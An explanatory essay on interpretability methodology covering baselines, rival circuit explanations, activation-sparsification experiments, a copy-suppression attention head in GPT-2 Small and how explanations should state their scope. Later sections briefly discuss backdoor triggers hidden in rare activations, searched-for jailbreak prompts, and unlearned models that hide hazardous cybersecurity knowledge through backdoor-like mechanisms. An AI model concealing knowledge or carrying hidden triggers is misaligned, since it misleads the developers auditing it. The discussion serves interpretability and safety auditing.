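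*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons routine and treating them as statistical tests. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of outscoring all of 20 randomised copies. Researchers can also use other comparison networks to answer narrower questions. They can randomise one block to test whether a result depends on what that block learned, or use a partly trained copy to test whether the result appeared before the model acquired the ability in question.

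Comparison with a random network is a weak test, however. Doing better than a random network shows that training produced something, but a clock network and a pizza network would both do better. To support the name of an operation, researchers need to compare the component with one that performs a plausible alternative, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* did with its artificial clock and pizza scores. For a neuron that supposedly normalises, researchers could build a fixed scaling and a gate by hand and put them through the same analysis. If the analysis labels all three "normalisation", the label doesn't show which one the network contains.

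### Whether one explanation has to win

One reply is that explanations needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations. Likewise, if two accounts of a network agree on everything a researcher wants to predict or control, the researcher can use either one.

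This reply is sound when its condition is met, but the condition is hard to meet. The clock and pizza accounts predict the same answer from the network in nearly every case, but they predict different mistakes if the network loses some of its circles. Accounts that name separate circuits can also predict the same outputs in every case but different results from editing the network. For example, if either of two circuits is enough to produce a harmful behaviour, a developer who knows about only one will delete it, and the behaviour will remain.

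Researchers have to measure whether rival circuits are interchangeable, and the results so far are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found interchangeable circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts could reasonably make differently, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. In that case, the circuit a researcher reports partly reflects choices that another competent researcher could have made differently.

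*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that researchers report all the explanations that survive their tests instead of picking one. It gives two reasons why several might survive. The tests may allow too many kinds of explanation, in which case researchers can restrict the candidates, for example by requiring simpler ones. Or the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient, in which case preferring simpler explanations would hide this, and more targeted interventions would work better. Someone who believes that each network carries out one true algorithm has even more reason to run such interventions, because identifying that algorithm requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

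For a single component, the list of operations that fit the evidence may be short enough to be useful. For example, the neuron described earlier, whose gate closes as a group's total activity rises, closely approximates division at totals between 10 and 20. A researcher who has tested only that range should report "divides or gates". A single test at a total of 50 would distinguish the two. If the network never produces totals above 20, both descriptions predict its behaviour equally well, but a developer who plans to amplify the group would draw opposite conclusions from them.

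## How much of a component's behaviour must an explanation cover?

The gate that closes as activity rises looks like division only at the totals a researcher tested, and most explanations of components have similar untested ranges. Researchers usually describe a neuron from the ordinary texts that activate it most strongly, so they know little about its weak activations or its response to unusual text. How serious this gap is depends partly on how much the network relies on the behaviour they left out, and researchers have begun to measure this reliance.

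### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues measured how much a model relies on its weaker activations, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model whose neurons their AI agents described. In each layer of this model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts, and the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons in total. The experiment, described in inneratom-ai, kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer for each token and set the other 3,776 to zero. This removed 92.2% of the experts' activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

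Removing so many activations at once is a demanding test, because weak contributions can add up. Suppose each of the 3,776 weak neurons adds a vector of length 0.01 to the residual stream. The sum has a length of about 38 if the vectors all point the same way, but only about 0.6 if they point in random directions, because they mostly cancel. The small rise in loss suggests that on the test text the weak activations either cancel or hardly affect the prediction.

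However, loss is an average over tokens, so a 2.9% rise could come from very different changes in the model's predictions. Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 2.058. If it rises equally on every token, the model gives each correct token about 6% less probability, for example 47% instead of 50%. But the average would rise just as much if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the probability of the correct token fell from 50% to 0.15% on the other one. If those rare tokens determined whether the model refuses a request, the weak activations would be essential to refusing.

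The result also doesn't identify neurons that the model could do without, because the experiment kept a different set for each token. The experiment ranked neurons against one another, whereas a description of a neuron covers part of that neuron's own range. A neuron whose activations reach 50 might be kept at 5, which is weak for that neuron, while one that never exceeds 1 might never be kept. A finding from Tigges and colleagues that is more relevant to descriptions is that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in their own top 3% or, for negative activations, their bottom 3%.

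The 92.2% figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which the experiment did not alter. Counting that expert's neurons, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested a similar cut in Gemma 3 4B, a dense model (one that uses all its neurons on every token). Keeping only a layer's strongest activations made the model predict text poorly, but training a linear map to adjust the remaining neurons' combined output largely repaired its predictions. The repaired model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model that used transcoders, which are learned, sparse replacements for MLP layers. So the strong activations contained most of the information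 needed for the predictions, but an explanation that listed only the strong neurons and what they add to the layer's output would omit whatever the map supplied.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of whether a component's activating texts belong together. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most strongly, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' did when the texts came from the whole activation range. Weak activations can still be meaningful. Cammarata gives the example of a Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. "Donald Trump" describes the neuron's strong activations well, but predictions of its weak activations based on that description would often be wrong.

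### Smaller shares, larger numbers

To see whether the Qwen result holds elsewhere, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. The study measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still had to keep about 20 times as many as the smallest.

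| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A neuron-by-neuron explanation of how the largest Gemma model predicts one token might therefore have to account for 286,000 activations, and for a somewhat different set at the next token. At this scale, small errors in descriptions matter. Tigges and colleagues tested their simulated activations one neuron at a time, so we can't tell from their results how well a model would work if simulations replaced hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. The errors might cancel or build up.

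These counts may be higher than necessary, because the strongest activations aren't always the most useful ones to keep. They also cover everything the model does when predicting ordinary text, whereas a narrow behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski discuss earlier work that traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. They found transcoder features that closely matched these neurons, and removing those features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Factual recall seems to be spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

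A neuron-by-neuron explanation therefore looks feasible for how a model adds two numbers, but much less feasible for why it predicts ordinary text as well as it does. Researchers may need units larger than neurons to explain text prediction. *The Expert Strikes Back* proposes treating each expert in a mixture-of-experts model as one unit and reports that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. It also reports that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models do, particularly when the router uses few experts at a time.

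That finding is a reason not to assume that results from a mixture-of-experts model hold for dense models. The router may also partly explain it. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from sorting similar tokens together. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the Qwen model, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is.

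### An attention head explained at 76.9%

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) gave what they believed was the most comprehensive account so far of one component's role in a language model. They studied an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. Other researchers had already come across the head in a task with sentences where, for example, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives some milk to someone. The right answer is "John", but the head lowered the score of "John", so on this task alone it seemed to work against the right answer.

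McDougall and colleagues studied the head on a broad sample of web text and found that it has a more general role, which they called copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes the model more likely to predict "war". This improves the model's predictions on most text, but in the task with John and Mary, copying an earlier word is correct.

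McDougall and colleagues first checked this account against the weights. For about 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. For about 96%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. These tests used simplified inputs, so the team also measured how much of the head's effect on real text the account covers.

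An attention head's output is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens it attends to. McDougall and colleagues kept a contribution only if its token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own score, and they replaced everything else with averages. They then compared the result with what happened when they replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average:

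share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when the whole contribution is averaged)

The "change" is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. For example, if averaging the head's whole contribution moves the probabilities by 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression moves them by 0.023, copy suppression explains 77% of the effect. The actual figure was 76.9%, and it was 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

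The share of behaviour explained depends heavily on the measure. McDougall and colleagues got 82% for the head's net effect on loss but only 45% for the absolute change in loss, because errors can cancel in a net figure. Suppose removing the head raises the loss by 3 on one token and lowers it by 1 on another, a net change of 2 and an absolute change of 4. If keeping only copy suppression leaves errors of +1 and −1, the net error is 0 and the absolute error is 2, so copy suppression seems to explain 100% of the effect by the first measure and 50% by the second. Cancellation matters for this head because it made the prediction worse almost as often as it made it better.

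A useless account can also score above zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50%, though none matched this head's 76.9%. That score is therefore less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero. In a stricter test, they recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier word, and this recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%, but with so many fitted numbers, the improvement is only partly evidence for the account.

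Some of the failures led to a better explanation. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten it suppressed most but wasn't at the top. In nine-tenths of these cases, the most suppressed word was a close relative, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suggested that the head suppresses a word together with its relatives. They did not explain exactly when the suppression happens or how strong it is.

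They also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in those models. Stolfo and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-2 Small also limits repetition through an entropy neuron, which lowers the model's confidence while a passage repeats. So even a full account of the head would not fully explain how GPT-2 Small avoids repeating itself.

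### Meanings that change with the dataset

McDougall and colleagues measured their 76.9% on an open copy of GPT-2's training text, and another collection of texts might have given a different figure. For neurons, the choice of texts can change even the description of what a neuron detects. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221, whose highest activations in one dataset strongly suggested that it detects song titles, but this pattern disappeared in other datasets.

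An explanation can miss part of a neuron's behaviour because researchers see only the activating texts that their dataset contains. Suppose a neuron responds equally to song titles, legal citations and recipe headings. In a music encyclopedia, its strongest activations will nearly all be song titles, and in a collection of court judgments they will be citations. Both descriptions would predict the neuron's response to new texts from the same collection very well, so an ordinary test on unseen texts would not reveal that either was incomplete. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, researchers studying BERT found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

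*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends using several datasets and distinguishing directions that represent a concept in one dataset from those that represent it everywhere. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed part of this advice in studying neurons that promote one particular next token. It drew each set of strongly activating prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied text collection. The paper also states that it did not study neurons outside their maximum range, so its findings cover only strong activations.

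Even a varied collection of ordinary text has gaps, so testingthewaters proposed also testing explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. For the last of these, an experimenter could invent a random environment with hidden rules, give the model a list of observations from it, and ask for the next one. The model can't have memorised the pattern, so this tests whether a neuron's description still holds in a new situation. The post also suggests using system prompts and glitch tokens, which are odd strings that can make models behave strangely.

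### Why rare inputs matter most for safety

Average loss weights each input by how often it occurs, which suits a researcher who wants to know how a model usually works. It is poorly suited to safety research, because rare behaviour can cause serious harm. Suppose a trigger phrase affects one token in a million, and an explanation leaves out the activations that respond to it. Even if removing those activations raised the loss on that token by 10, the average would rise by only 0.00001. The experiment on the Qwen model allowed a rise thousands of times larger.

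An attacker looking for a jailbreak can try thousands of strange prompts and keep the one that works, so a prompt's rarity in ordinary text gives little protection. An explanation drawn from ordinary text is least reliable on these strange prompts.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, some through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. A developer who tested such a model only on the questions it had learned to fail could easily and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

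Examining weights can help, because weights don't depend on which texts a researcher tries. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in modified models with the same neurons in the originals, and used the differences to look for hidden behaviours. But weights can also be misleading, because a large weight can connect two components that never interact on ordinary data (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

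A researcher explaining ordinary behaviour can reasonably leave out a connection between two features that don't normally activate together. A safety researcher has to ask whether an unusual prompt could activate both at once, since the connection might then affect the output. Whether the weight counts as noise or a possible vulnerability therefore depends on which inputs the explanation is supposed to cover.

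### What a scope statement should contain

No percentage of coverage is enough for every purpose. An account of 77% of a head's effect can establish the head's main role, but even 99% coverage can't rule out a backdoor in the remaining 1%. By ARC's standard, full understanding would require explaining the rest as well. Researchers who claim less can say exactly what they have explained, such as 77% of the copy-suppression head's effect.

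| What to state | The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|
| Inputs | An open copy of the model's training text, mostly web pages |
| Activation range | All levels of effect, with the best coverage where the head matters most |
| Share of effect covered | 76.9% of the direct effect on output probabilities, or 45% by absolute change in loss; many other heads score above 50% |
| Known failures | Common words such as "of" and "that"; no account of exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a word |

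An explanation should list the kinds of text researchers tested it on and the kinds they deliberately left out. An auditor learns much more from "tested on web text, not on jailbreaks" than from "tested on 10 billion tokens", because a very large collection can still contain almost none of the prompts the auditor cares about.

An activation range needs a unit, such as a percentile or a fraction of the maximum. If a neuron's maximum activation is 20 and its top 3% of activations start at 2, that top 3% includes many activations that a cutoff at half the maximum would leave out. Cammarata is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons and prefers to follow each neuron's natural range. Researchers can do that and still report the cutoff they used.

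Readers can learn little from the share of effect unless they know how it was measured and have something to compare it with, as the other heads' scores show. The share is also an estimate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting uncertainty from the choice of explanation as well as from the choice of texts. For the copy-suppression head, that would include how much the share changes when the researcher keeps 2% or 10% of the predicted tokens instead of 5%.

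Known failures are often the most useful part of a report for the next researcher. Finding that the head suppresses "prisons" but suppresses "prison" even more suggests a better hypothesis, which the 76.9% figure alone does not. Failures can also show where an explanation is unsafe to use. If a neuron's description fails on gibberish, a developer shouldn't rely on that neuron to detect jailbreaks that contain random strings, even if the description is accurate on ordinary prose.
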